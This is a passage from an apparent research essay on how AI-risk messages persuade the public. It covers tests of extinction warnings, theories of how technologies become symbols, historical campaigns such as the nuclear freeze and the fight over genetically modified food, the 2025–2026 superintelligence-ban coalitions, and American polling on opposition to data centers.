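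The trial randomly assigned the arguments but not people's anger. People who already distrusted technology companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign, in which case making other people angry would increase signing less than the correlation suggests. Some experimental evidence from outside AI supports a causal effect of anger. In 2011, the political scientist Nicholas Valentino and colleagues reported that anger motivated people to take part in politics more than anxiety or enthusiasm did, and one of their studies induced the emotions experimentally.

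People usually need someone to blame before they get angry. They can blame the owner of an unwanted building or the company that sold a biased hiring program, but an extinction warning may mention only a machine that does not exist yet. That could explain part of extinction's low score. If so, campaigners could improve the message by naming the people taking the risk.

Some activists already name culprits when they warn about AI. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes Emma, a London bartender who joined the protest group Pull The Plug after a summer of growing alarm about catastrophic risks from AI. She first took direct action by helping to disrupt a technology industry dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking. At an earlier protest, another member told an AI conference that the men handling the technology were, at best, completely incompetent, and the clip got 153,000 likes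 on Instagram. Nobody appears to have tested whether an extinction message works better when it names culprits.

Other evidence favors fearful messages. A dissertation experiment with 1,200 Americans used three articles about AI, one fearful, one hopeful and one mixed, and found that fear strongly influenced how people responded. But the experiment used only one article of each kind, so the fearful one may have influenced people for other reasons, such as being clearer or better argued. A survey at a Harvard event is even weaker evidence, because the people surveyed had chosen to attend.

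Fear and anger may also arise together. In Sinclair and colleagues' climate trial, imagining a bad future increased both, along with intentions to act. If AI warnings work the same way, campaigners may not gain much from asking which of the two emotions matters.

### What extinction warnings do change

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading roughly seven or eight pages of explanation. One text said that nobody understands how AI models "think", while its counterpart referred to the mechanisms behind the models. Among the 718 people in this comparison, the human-like wording had little or no effect.

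To check that reading could change opinions at all in a single session, the researchers also gave 100 people a "doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One passage compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. The analysis included the 97 people who passed a reading test. The packet substantially changed their views and led them to describe AI in more human terms.

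Severe warnings can therefore change opinions in under an hour, and a text's claims seem to matter more than whether it uses human-like words. However, these readers were paid to concentrate and had to answer questions about each article. Someone scrolling past a headline would absorb much less. Hou and colleagues also measured views right after the reading and did not ask anyone to act on them.

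*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested much shorter texts on many more people. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. All the participants were American except half of the 3,000 in the second experiment, who were British.

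Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

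These results do not contradict the rankings, which did not measure belief.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already causes. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who in 2023 called the extinction warnings self-serving hype and said they distracted the public and regulators from biased algorithms, exploited workers and the climate harm of computing. That June, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

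If extinction headlines distract people from present harms, those who read the headlines should rate these harms lower than the control group does. Hoes and Gilardi compared the groups' ratings of whether AI is capable of causing each harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p value |
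|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The researchers adjusted the p values to reduce false positives, because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect.

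Only one of the six changes is in the direction the distraction hypothesis predicts. In the second experiment, extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points, just short of statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this drop. Its figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so any distraction there was slight. The evidence is strong enough to reject a large effect on these ratings, but the paper's title is somewhat stronger than its results justify.

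Ratings may also be a poor measure of distraction. Someone can rate both extinction and biased algorithms eight out of ten, but newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly accepts the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

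*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the steps in the argument that talk of extinction distracts institutions. Such talk would have to increase hype and investment, or give technology executives more influence, and either effect would then have to draw effort away from present harms. The paper presents the link with investment as doubtful, because the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. It gives more weight to the concern about executives, who could use their influence to promote self-regulation in place of binding rules.

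*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial and similar criticism, defends attention to extinction by arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. By that standard, critics who call the danger speculative would also need to show that its probability is extremely low. The argument does not settle how much time regulators should spend on extinction, since present harms need attention too.

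Messages about AI's current harms may also distract people from existential risk. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to explain social issues, recommends a definition of AI that lowers people's existential fear. This helps campaigners who want people to think about biased decisions instead of killer robots, but campaigners who believe extinction is a serious possibility would find it falsely reassuring.

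### Messages in favor of AI

Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a consultancy study, looked for the best way to argue for AI in Britain. It included a randomized test with 2,004 adults and a separate survey of 102 members of Parliament. The public found most persuasive the promise that AI would shorten waiting times and make the National Health Service more efficient. This modest promise did better than dramatic visions of a transformed society among all age groups and across political divides.

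This result resembles the low scores for extinction. People seem to prefer claims about familiar parts of their lives, whether hopeful or alarming. A promise that AI will end all disease may therefore share some weaknesses with a warning that it will kill everyone. Teneo sells communications advice, and its report has "Winning the AI Argument" in the title, so its findings deserve the same caution as campaigners' findings.

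### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to start with everyday harms and then direct public pressure toward rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. For example, outrage over a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A law requiring such tests to protect children might later help catch a more dangerous system.

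Campaigners who prefer to state the extinction risk plainly can point to ControlAI, a British group that briefs politicians on it directly. With three full-time staff, ControlAI persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The statement they supported cites the experts' warning about extinction. In a 2025 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued more generally that listeners respond better to someone who treats the danger as an ordinary, serious concern. He thinks people who raise it apologetically teach listeners that it is embarrassing.

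ControlAI's success does not show that the same message would work on the public. A politician who agrees to a briefing gets time to ask questions, and may gain attention by signing early. Adding a name to a statement is also easy, and Britain has yet to pass the law on powerful AI that the campaign wants. Without a comparison group of politicians who heard about jobs or children instead, nobody can tell how much of the success came from the subject and how much from persistent lobbying.

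The parliamentarians do show that a message can be useful without being popular. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the AI safety movement has worked mostly behind the scenes, through researchers in AI companies and experts in government and think tanks. For that approach, convincing a few hundred officials may matter more than mildly worrying a million voters. The approach helps less when politicians need to know that voters will support them against a well-funded industry.

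A protest movement may also depend on a small minority. Suppose a million people see a message about jobs and another million see one about extinction. The jobs message gets 20,000 petition signatures and 100 regular volunteers, while the extinction message gets 5,000 signatures and 300 volunteers. The jobs message would do better in a message test, but an organizer might prefer the extinction message. Even that message produces only about one volunteer for every 3,300 people, so a test with 1,063 participants would probably include none.

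Sign-ups to PauseAI, an international campaign group, doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, Formosa Deportiva reports. They reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. An extinction warning can clearly recruit volunteers. But PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, and few leaflets can offer a messenger who has left a leading AI company over the danger.

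Some groups are trying to get more people to talk about AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where video creators who usually cover romance novels, climate change or technology tips learned how to talk about rogue AI. Followers may trust a familiar presenter more than a scientist they have never heard of, but view counts alone would not show whether they do. A fair test would have the same presenters cover different harms and measure what their viewers did next.

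Averages can also hide differences in how audiences respond. Trippenbach and colleagues divided respondents to Seismic's five-country survey into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions, and recommend two of the groups to campaigners. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people, use AI eagerly but fear for their own jobs. The "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, feel more secure in their jobs and worry more about the climate and future generations.

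The researchers picked these groups partly because their members already vote, protest or sign petitions more than most people, so they would probably be easier to mobilize for almost any cause. The survey that identified them was separate from the message test, so it does not show which messages would move them. A useful follow-up would test whether World Guardians, who already worry about the planet's future, respond better to messages about extinction than the public as a whole does.

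Honesty is another reason to speak plainly. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs may look manipulative once listeners find out. Andrew Ng strongly disagrees that AI threatens humanity with extinction, but he respects people who sincerely say it does. He objects to organizations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI, and argues that one-sided campaigns lead to bad laws. As an example, he says that fear of nuclear power held back a fairly safe source of energy, and more people died from air pollution as a result.

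Testing messages is not dishonest in itself, and companies do it too. A campaigner can truthfully talk about several harms and use a test to decide which to mention first. The practice becomes deceptive if the campaigner exaggerates the popular harm or hides the purpose of the laws they want. The Zurich experiments suggest that people can hear about one harm without forgetting another. A campaigner can also start with jobs and still talk about extinction, since Engagious began its script with present concerns and reached catastrophe later.

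The hardest part of the plan is turning concern about the harms that move people into laws against catastrophic ones. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that public pressure could lead only to content warnings or age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without building any capacity to control advanced AI. They compare their plan with environmental politics, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting agenda, but they do not claim that AI will follow the same course.

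In the fall of 2025, California adopted rules for companion chatbots, after the deaths of young users, and a separate law requiring leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The catastrophic-risk law grew out of a stronger bill that the governor had vetoed a year earlier, not out of the chatbot rules, and its supporters had warned of catastrophe from the start. Public anger over chatbots may have made it easier to pass, but nobody has shown that it did.

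## How a technology acquires a symbol, and how a symbol joins groups that disagree

Message tests give people a ready-made description of a harm. Outside a test, people often encounter a new technology before they have words for it, and they work out what sort of thing it is from the news and from each other. Social psychologists have studied this process since the 1950s, in cases including psychoanalysis and genetic engineering, and their work helps explain how an unfamiliar technology acquires a particular image. Whether that image then helps build a political coalition is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from history.

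### Anchoring and objectification

In 1961 the French social psychologist Serge Moscovici published a study of how psychoanalysis had spread from clinics and universities to the general public. One of the two processes he described was anchoring, which means fitting an unfamiliar thing into a category people already know. A French Catholic who had never met an analyst could think of a session as a kind of confession, and would then judge the analyst partly by the standards that apply to priests.

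How people categorize a technology affects what they expect from it and which remedies they consider. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as an appliance will expect the maker to recall it when it goes wrong. If they think of advanced AI as a weapon, a treaty will seem more natural than a recall.

Objectification means giving an abstract idea a concrete form. The psychologist Jean-Claude Abric explains that people sort, select and simplify the available information. In Moscovici's study, many people had reduced Freud's theory to something like a diagram, with the conscious mind above, the unconscious below and repression between them, producing "complexes". They had left out sexual drive, which was central for Freud. People then spoke of a complex as if it were a physical condition that a neighbor might have.

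The theory is better at describing an image that has already caught on than at predicting which one will. Almost any popular picture of a technology could count as objectification, so an example that fits is weak evidence for the theory.

### Genes and tomatoes

Wolfgang Wagner, Nicole Kronberger and Franz Seifert (2002) extended these ideas in *Collective symbolic coping with new technology*. Collective symbolic coping is the way a society makes sense of something new and possibly threatening by talking about it and forming images of it. It has four stages:

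- awareness, when the news or a political dispute brings the technology to public attention
- divergence, when many competing images and interpretations circulate
- convergence, when a few of them come to dominate
- normalization, when the technology becomes part of ordinary life and common sense

In *Conspiracy theories as quasi-religious mentality*, Franks, Bangerter and Bauer (2013) apply the same model to conspiracy theories, which they think turn vague anxiety into specific fears.

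Wagner and colleagues drew on Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, which asked people whether statements about biology were true. One statement was that genetically modified tomatoes contain genes but ordinary tomatoes do not. All tomatoes contain genes, but in 1996 only about a third of Europeans rejected it. Another statement was that eating a genetically modified fruit could change a person's own genes.

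Wagner and colleagues interpreted these two mistakes about biology as parts of a coherent picture, in which a gene is a foreign substance that scientists put into a tomato and that might infect whoever eats it. People had anchored genetic engineering to contamination, and the tomato gave them an image of it. Threatening images of this kind were more common where public controversy was recent and intense, so the controversy may have spread the images along with facts about the technology. People who already held the images may also have intensified the controversy.

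True-or-false questions are a crude way to detect a mental image. *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* cites a survey in which 57% of Americans knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes, and another in which 20% of Europeans thought that genetically modified food could change their own genes. If 40% of people guessed at random on the second question, half of them would endorse the belief, producing the whole 20% without anyone having pictured an infection.

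*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports on 55 focus group sessions in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Participants knew little about genetic engineering, but most of their concerns did not depend on false beliefs about it. They asked who would benefit, who had decided to develop the crops, and who would be responsible if something went wrong.

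Many of them cited BSE, or "mad cow disease", as typical of how governments and companies behave. They had also anchored modified food to something familiar, in their case past failures by institutions. Teaching them about tomato genes would not have reassured them, and an AI company that responds to public distrust by explaining neural networks could make the same mistake.

### Condensation symbols

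A picture of a tomato can evoke a fear of infection, but a political symbol often evokes several feelings at once. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the American political scientist Murray Edelman distinguished referential symbols from condensation symbols. Referential symbols, such as accident statistics, refer to facts that people can check. A condensation symbol combines many emotions and memories in one sign, and people who respond to it seldom check it against the facts.

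Edelman took the distinction from the linguist Edward Sapir. Sapir (1934) gave the national flag as an example of a symbol that seems merely to refer to something but carries strong feeling. He thought the feeling could spread to situations far removed from the symbol's original meaning. Two soldiers' widows may see grief and pride in the same flag, and both will defend it.

The same object can be either kind of symbol. METR's chart is referential for an engineer who reads the axis and checks the error bars. For someone who reposts it with the words "it's over", the chart may stand for a lost career, distrust of billionaires and a childhood memory of *Terminator*.

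Edelman worried at least as much about symbols that calm people. Politicians can create a regulatory agency that reassures the public while the regulated companies keep getting most of what they want. A voluntary AI safety pledge could have the same effect. Edelman argued largely from political examples and did not measure what the public felt, so his account is a useful hypothesis about how symbols work.

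### What a symbol can do for a coalition

If a company wanted to build a waste incinerator outside a small town, a mother might oppose it because her son has asthma, a farmer because of land prices, and a retired accountant because the town would guarantee the loan. They might vote for different parties and argue about almost any environmental law, but to campaign together they need to agree only that the incinerator should not be built. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept the same conclusion for different reasons.

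The incinerator also gives people a company to blame and a council vote on a particular evening, a large advantage over a general worry about pollution. Similarly, Franks and colleagues argue that many conspiracy theories remain talk, but some lead to collective action because they identify a target and give people concrete, believable reasons to act.

Groups that disagree can unite more easily around a single decision than around a long program. Suppose that each of five groups has a 90% chance of accepting any given demand, independently of the others. The chance that all five accept one demand is 0.9^5, or 59%. The chance that all five accept ten demands is 0.9^50, or about half of 1%. The true figure would be higher, because real groups bargain and a group that accepts one demand is more likely to accept another. But a coalition with a long program still has to keep it vague or do without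 some of its members.

An alliance formed to stop one thing can end once the decision is made. Symbols may also work better on people who have already joined a movement than on anyone else. Bajusz (2022) examined visual protests by opponents of genetically modified crops in Hungary between 2005 and 2015, and concluded that the protests conveyed feeling and identity rather than facts. They were public rituals that affirmed the protesters' view of the world.

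Three older campaigns give some idea of what these advantages are worth.

| | Nuclear freeze | Modified food in Europe | US National Data Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | The word "freeze" | "Frankenfood" | One federal computer center |
| Main target | US and Soviet arms programs | Monsanto and food regulators | The Bureau of the Budget |
| Decision to contest | Local and state ballots, votes in Congress | Supermarket stock, EU approvals | Whether to fund the center |
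| Outcome | A House resolution but no freeze | Almost six years without new approvals | Congress never funded it |

### The nuclear freeze, 1980–1984

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, wrote a short proposal for a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Specialists had spent decades arguing about warhead numbers and missile accuracy, but people could understand a freeze without knowing about either.

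In November 1980, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved a nuclear weapons freeze, including many who voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day. By the end of 1982, the freeze had won in nine of the ten states that held a referendum. Pacifists could support it as a step toward disarmament, arms-control specialists could support it as the start of a treaty, and others could support it because new missiles were expensive. Unions, doctors and many Catholic bishops also joined. The freeze had this support well before ABC broadcast *The Day After*.

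The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed an amended one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. Later that month it also voted to fund the MX missile, the kind of weapon a freeze would have prevented. Many groups could interpret the word "freeze" in their own way, and politicians could endorse it without giving up much. The Senate voted the freeze down in October, and Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in 1984.

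The campaign built a coalition and changed what politicians felt obliged to say, but the superpowers never adopted the freeze it asked for. They did sign a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles, though historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve.

### Genetically modified food, 1996–2004

The modified tomato was sold as food in Britain before it was portrayed as a monster. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains started selling paste made from modified tomatoes, clearly labelled and at a low price, and it sold well. The next month the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. That autumn, soybeans from the United States reached Europe with Monsanto's modified beans mixed in and unlabelled. Soy is used in many processed foods, so shoppers who could choose not to buy the tomato paste could no longer easily avoid modified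 ingredients.

Among opponents of genetically modified food, conservation groups worried about wildlife, consumer groups about choice, and small farmers about companies that owned the seeds. "Frankenfood", a word from a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*, became common in British headlines in early 1999. The word linked the new food to a familiar story about scientists who lose control of what they make. Most large British supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand products that year. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crop or food between October 1998 and May 2004, and it introduced strict labeling and tracing rules before resuming approvals.

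Marris and colleagues' groups met between September 1998 and October 1999, while the public dispute grew much fiercer in Britain and France. Yet participants' arguments hardly changed over the period, and they were similar in all five countries even though the dispute was far more intense in some than in others.

Private unease alone therefore cannot explain why a controversy breaks out in one country or year and not another. Focus groups show which arguments people use, but not how many people hold them or how strongly. Eurobarometer surveys recorded falling support for genetically modified food between 1996 and 1999, so the same arguments may have been persuading more people.

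The groups also help explain why the supermarket shelf mattered. Participants wanted labels partly to protect themselves, but also so that they could boycott the products and signal other concerns to manufacturers. They could do this during their normal shopping, without joining an organization. People can't oppose loss of control over AI through a comparable choice about what to buy.

### The National Data Center, 1965–1968

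The American case is the closest to a hypothetical risk, because the symbol was a building that did not exist. In 1965 a committee of economists proposed a federal data center where researchers could use statistics that government agencies each kept on their own computer tapes. The Bureau of the Budget took up the plan, which supporters thought of as a better library for economists.

Critics of the proposed national data center feared it would hold a file on every American. Representative Cornelius Gallagher, a Democrat from New Jersey, held hearings in July 1966, where the Republican Frank Horton argued that scattered records protected privacy. Liberals who feared police surveillance, conservatives who feared federal power, and people who resented being treated as a number on a punch card could oppose the center together. The law professor Arthur Miller later called the proposal a "lightning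 rod" for vague discontent about computers.

In 1968 a House committee recommended that work on the center wait until officials had found a way to guarantee privacy. Congress never funded the center, so its opponents won without a mass movement and before it had harmed anyone.

The victory was narrow, however, because a campaign can defeat a technology's symbol and leave the technology almost untouched. Federal agencies kept moving their records onto computers, and so did credit bureaus, which held the sort of personal details that people had feared the center would collect. Congress passed a general privacy law for federal records only in 1974, after the Watergate scandal.

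### AI coalitions built on texts

Campaigners against advanced AI have mostly tried to unite people around statements. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably.

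AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities among the first signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute had recorded 134,015 signatures.

The institute also published a poll. Its announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reports that 5% of Americans supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. This does not follow, because the 95% includes people with no opinion and people who might accept a race under some rules. A better figure from the same poll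 is the 64% who thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

Like the freeze, the statement makes one demand that people can support for different reasons. But it does not identify who should impose the ban, and it gave signatories no vote to campaign for. In an earlier letter, in 2023, the same institute asked AI laboratories to pause their most advanced training for six months. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that more than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who later founded an AI company. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter did not change the industry's pace.

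The institute's next attempt, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was much longer, with 33 principles ranging from an off-switch for powerful AI to criminal penalties for some executives. It came out of a meeting of about 90 people at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* reports that the attendees did not know who else was coming until they arrived. The organizers deliberately left out the AI industry. The declaration's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck.

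Such different groups were probably able to accept a program of that length because most of its principles are broad. Hardly anyone favors harmful monopolies or wants AI to exploit children. Where the text is more specific, signatories have more to disagree about. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, signed but noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

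The declaration and the campaigns around it often use anchoring. One principle compares chatbots to drugs, which companies must test before selling. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* describes a later letter to President Trump in which conservative groups, some led by signers of the declaration, compared AI to nuclear material and aircraft. The coalition lacks objectification, because no single picture comes to mind for all 33 principles.

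The declaration also names no opponent, referring only to "AI companies" in general. A later petition for it, *Pro Human Declaration*, opens with Musk and Sam Altman and accuses them of working to keep AI unregulated for profit. Whoever wrote the petition seems to have thought it needed specific people to blame if it was to attract a million signatures.

### What followed the declaration

On September 15, 2026, the institute brought many of these people together in Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, lists the speakers, who had come for different reasons. Randi Weingarten represented teachers; Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, wanted protection for children; and Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic over the danger of superintelligence. An archbishop and an evangelical leader also spoke.

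WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports an audience of nearly 300 and little agreement about what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, along with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. These proposals would be hard for a president to pursue together. The two men also differed over who should act. Stan (2026), in *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI*, reports that Bannon thought Congress was too slow and preferred executive action.

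The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI. Earlier that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to impose one and ban superintelligence, but it has not become law. The day before the assembly, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium because he thought it would let China overtake the United States. The House was preparing to vote on a much narrower measure about the effect of data centers on electricity bills.

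The declaration came out only in March 2026, so it is too early to call it a failure. The freeze campaign needed about three years to get its resolution through the House, and people who disagree about nearly everything else have now appeared together and backed a common text on AI. But the freeze campaign had already won local votes in its first year, and the AI coalition has not yet given its supporters a similar decision to campaign over.

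### Money, organization and elite conflict

A skeptic would say that symbols get credit for organizers' work. In 1977 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that a society always has plenty of grievances, and that movements grow when they get money, staff and organizations. Other researchers emphasize political opportunity, especially conflict among powerful people, which gives outsiders allies and makes a campaign seem worth joining.

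The Pro-Human coalition fits this view well. The Future of Life Institute has more than 35 full-time staff and organized both the New Orleans meeting and the assembly. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that the institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Elites were also divided. Days before the assembly, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, while the president dismissed the danger.

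The older cases fit at least as well. The political scientist David Meyer has argued that the freeze grew when Reagan's hard line deprived moderate arms-control experts of influence and led them to ally with protesters. In Europe, environmental groups had experienced staff, and rival supermarkets had a commercial reason to outdo one another. The National Data Center faced almost no mass opposition, and most of the damage to the proposal came from a few members of Congress with the power to hold hearings.

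Symbols can still matter despite this objection. The National Data Center was one proposal with a name and a budget, so Gallagher could hold a hearing about it in a way he could not have for hundreds of separate tape libraries that posed many of the same dangers. Organizers also choose symbols and pay to spread them, which makes the two explanations hard to separate afterward.

The best evidence would come from places that differ in only one respect. Suppose researchers found four groups of otherwise similar towns and counted the new campaign volunteers in each. The figures here are invented.

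| Volunteers per 10,000 adults | No paid organizer | Paid organizer |
|---|---|---|
| No local symbol | 1 | 6 |
| Local symbol | 2 | 15 |

In these figures, a symbol adds one volunteer where nobody is organizing and nine where somebody is. That would mean symbols and organization depend on each other. If the skeptic is right, the bottom-right number should be about 7. If symbols matter most, the bottom-left number should be far above 2, because people would gather around the symbol before any organizer arrived.

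Historians could also compare when an image such as "Frankenfood" spread in each country with when campaign groups there received grants and hired staff. If the image repeatedly spread first, it would be hard to explain as a product of the money, but if it spread only after the groups had grown, that would support the skeptic's view.

An experiment could test whether a coalition forms and lasts, which ordinary message tests do not. Researchers would invite progressives and conservatives to a real local meeting about AI. Every invitation would come from the same organizer and make the same request, but half would contain a general statement of principles and half would describe one named project and an upcoming vote on it. Everyone would know the other side had also been invited. The researchers would record who came, then check a few months later whether the mixed groups were still meeting.

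Studying the institute's advertising would be cheaper. Researchers could compare volunteering, letters to politicians and candidates' positions in the five states with those in similar states, before and after the advertisements began. The institute chose the five states, so they may have differed from the others from the start. If the institute randomly selected towns or counties for its next round of advertisements, that would remove the problem at very little extra cost.

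## Data centers as the symbol of AI

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store data and run software. The largest ones train and run AI models, and they need a lot of land, electricity and cooling water. When a data center is proposed, people with quite different complaints can all fight the same decision, as they could with the National Data Center in the 1960s. Campaigners against superintelligence have not yet found a similar decision to fight.

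Americans turned against data centers very quickly, and in November 2026 voters restricted them almost everywhere they had the chance. It is less clear how much of this anger is about AI, or whether it will help people who want rules on dangerous AI systems.

### How opinion changed

In December 2025, most Americans were barely paying attention to data centers, according to *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025). The best evidence of how opinion changed comes from polls that repeated their questions. Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, found that opposition to a data center near home rose from 42% of Americans in September 2025 to 51% in February 2026, as Futurism reports. By August 2026, 75% opposed an AI data center in their area, including 61% who were strongly opposed, according to Common Dreams.

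The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) shows a similar trend at a lower level. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. This was the largest change on any AI question in Annenberg's surveys.

Other pollsters asked only once, and their results differ widely. A November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans by Harvard and MIT researchers found more support than opposition, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found heavy opposition the following March. The *Data Center Opinion Project*, a survey of more than 3,200 adults by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, also found heavy opposition in June 2026. But a poll by the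 consultancy Milltown Partners, published the same month in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, found slightly more support than opposition. In August, the research firm Public First and ITIF, a technology policy think tank, ran a poll comparing data centers with nine other kinds of development.

| Date | Poll | What people judged | Against | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Harvard and MIT | A data center in their area | 32% | 40% |
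| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | New data centers in their area | 49% | 21% |
| March 2026 | Gallup | An AI data center in their area | 71% | About 25% |
| June 2026 | UVA National Security Institute | A new data center in their area for AI | 65% | Under 20% |
| June 2026 | Milltown Partners | A data center near their home | 34% | 38% |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | New data centers in their area | 61% | 14% |
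| August 2026 | Public First and ITIF | A new data center in their community | 46% | 26% |

Gallup found 39 points more opposition than the Harvard–MIT poll had four months earlier, but opposition did not rise by that much. The Harvard–MIT survey also asked about jobs and economic growth, which may have reminded people of the benefits. Ipsos polled in the same month but asked about new AI data centers, and 47% opposed them, according to Tom's Hardware. The Virginia poll told respondents that the building was "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology". Annenberg offered the option of neither supporting nor opposing a data center, and a quarter of respondents chose it.

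Gallup asked a similarly worded question about nuclear power plants, and 53% opposed having one in their area. That figure has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001, so a larger share of Americans now opposes a local data center than has ever opposed a local nuclear plant in Gallup's polling.

Many people who reject a data center near home accept the industry in general. *Data Center Survey Memo* (2026), by the climate advocacy group Climate Power, reports that 43% of voters supported building data centers in the United States and 34% opposed it. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, offered three opinions. The most popular, at 42%, was that data centers bring benefits but need stronger rules. Another 29% wanted communities to limit construction. ARI combines these two groups to say that 71% want stronger rules or limits, which is true but hides the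 disagreement between them.

### Who joined the opposition

Opposition crosses party lines, though Democrats feel more strongly. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed a local data center. Adults under 30 were the most opposed age group, at 70%, although young people are usually the most receptive to new technology.

The movement against data centers includes people who seldom campaign together. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of it to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a site run by Elon Musk's company xAI. In Joliet, Illinois, Black and Latino residents had already spent years fighting pollution from warehouses and trucks. Fortune (2025) describes families in Republican areas who faced higher bills and whose children slept in basements with headphones on because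 of the noise. Senator Bernie Sanders and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, have both spoken against data centers.

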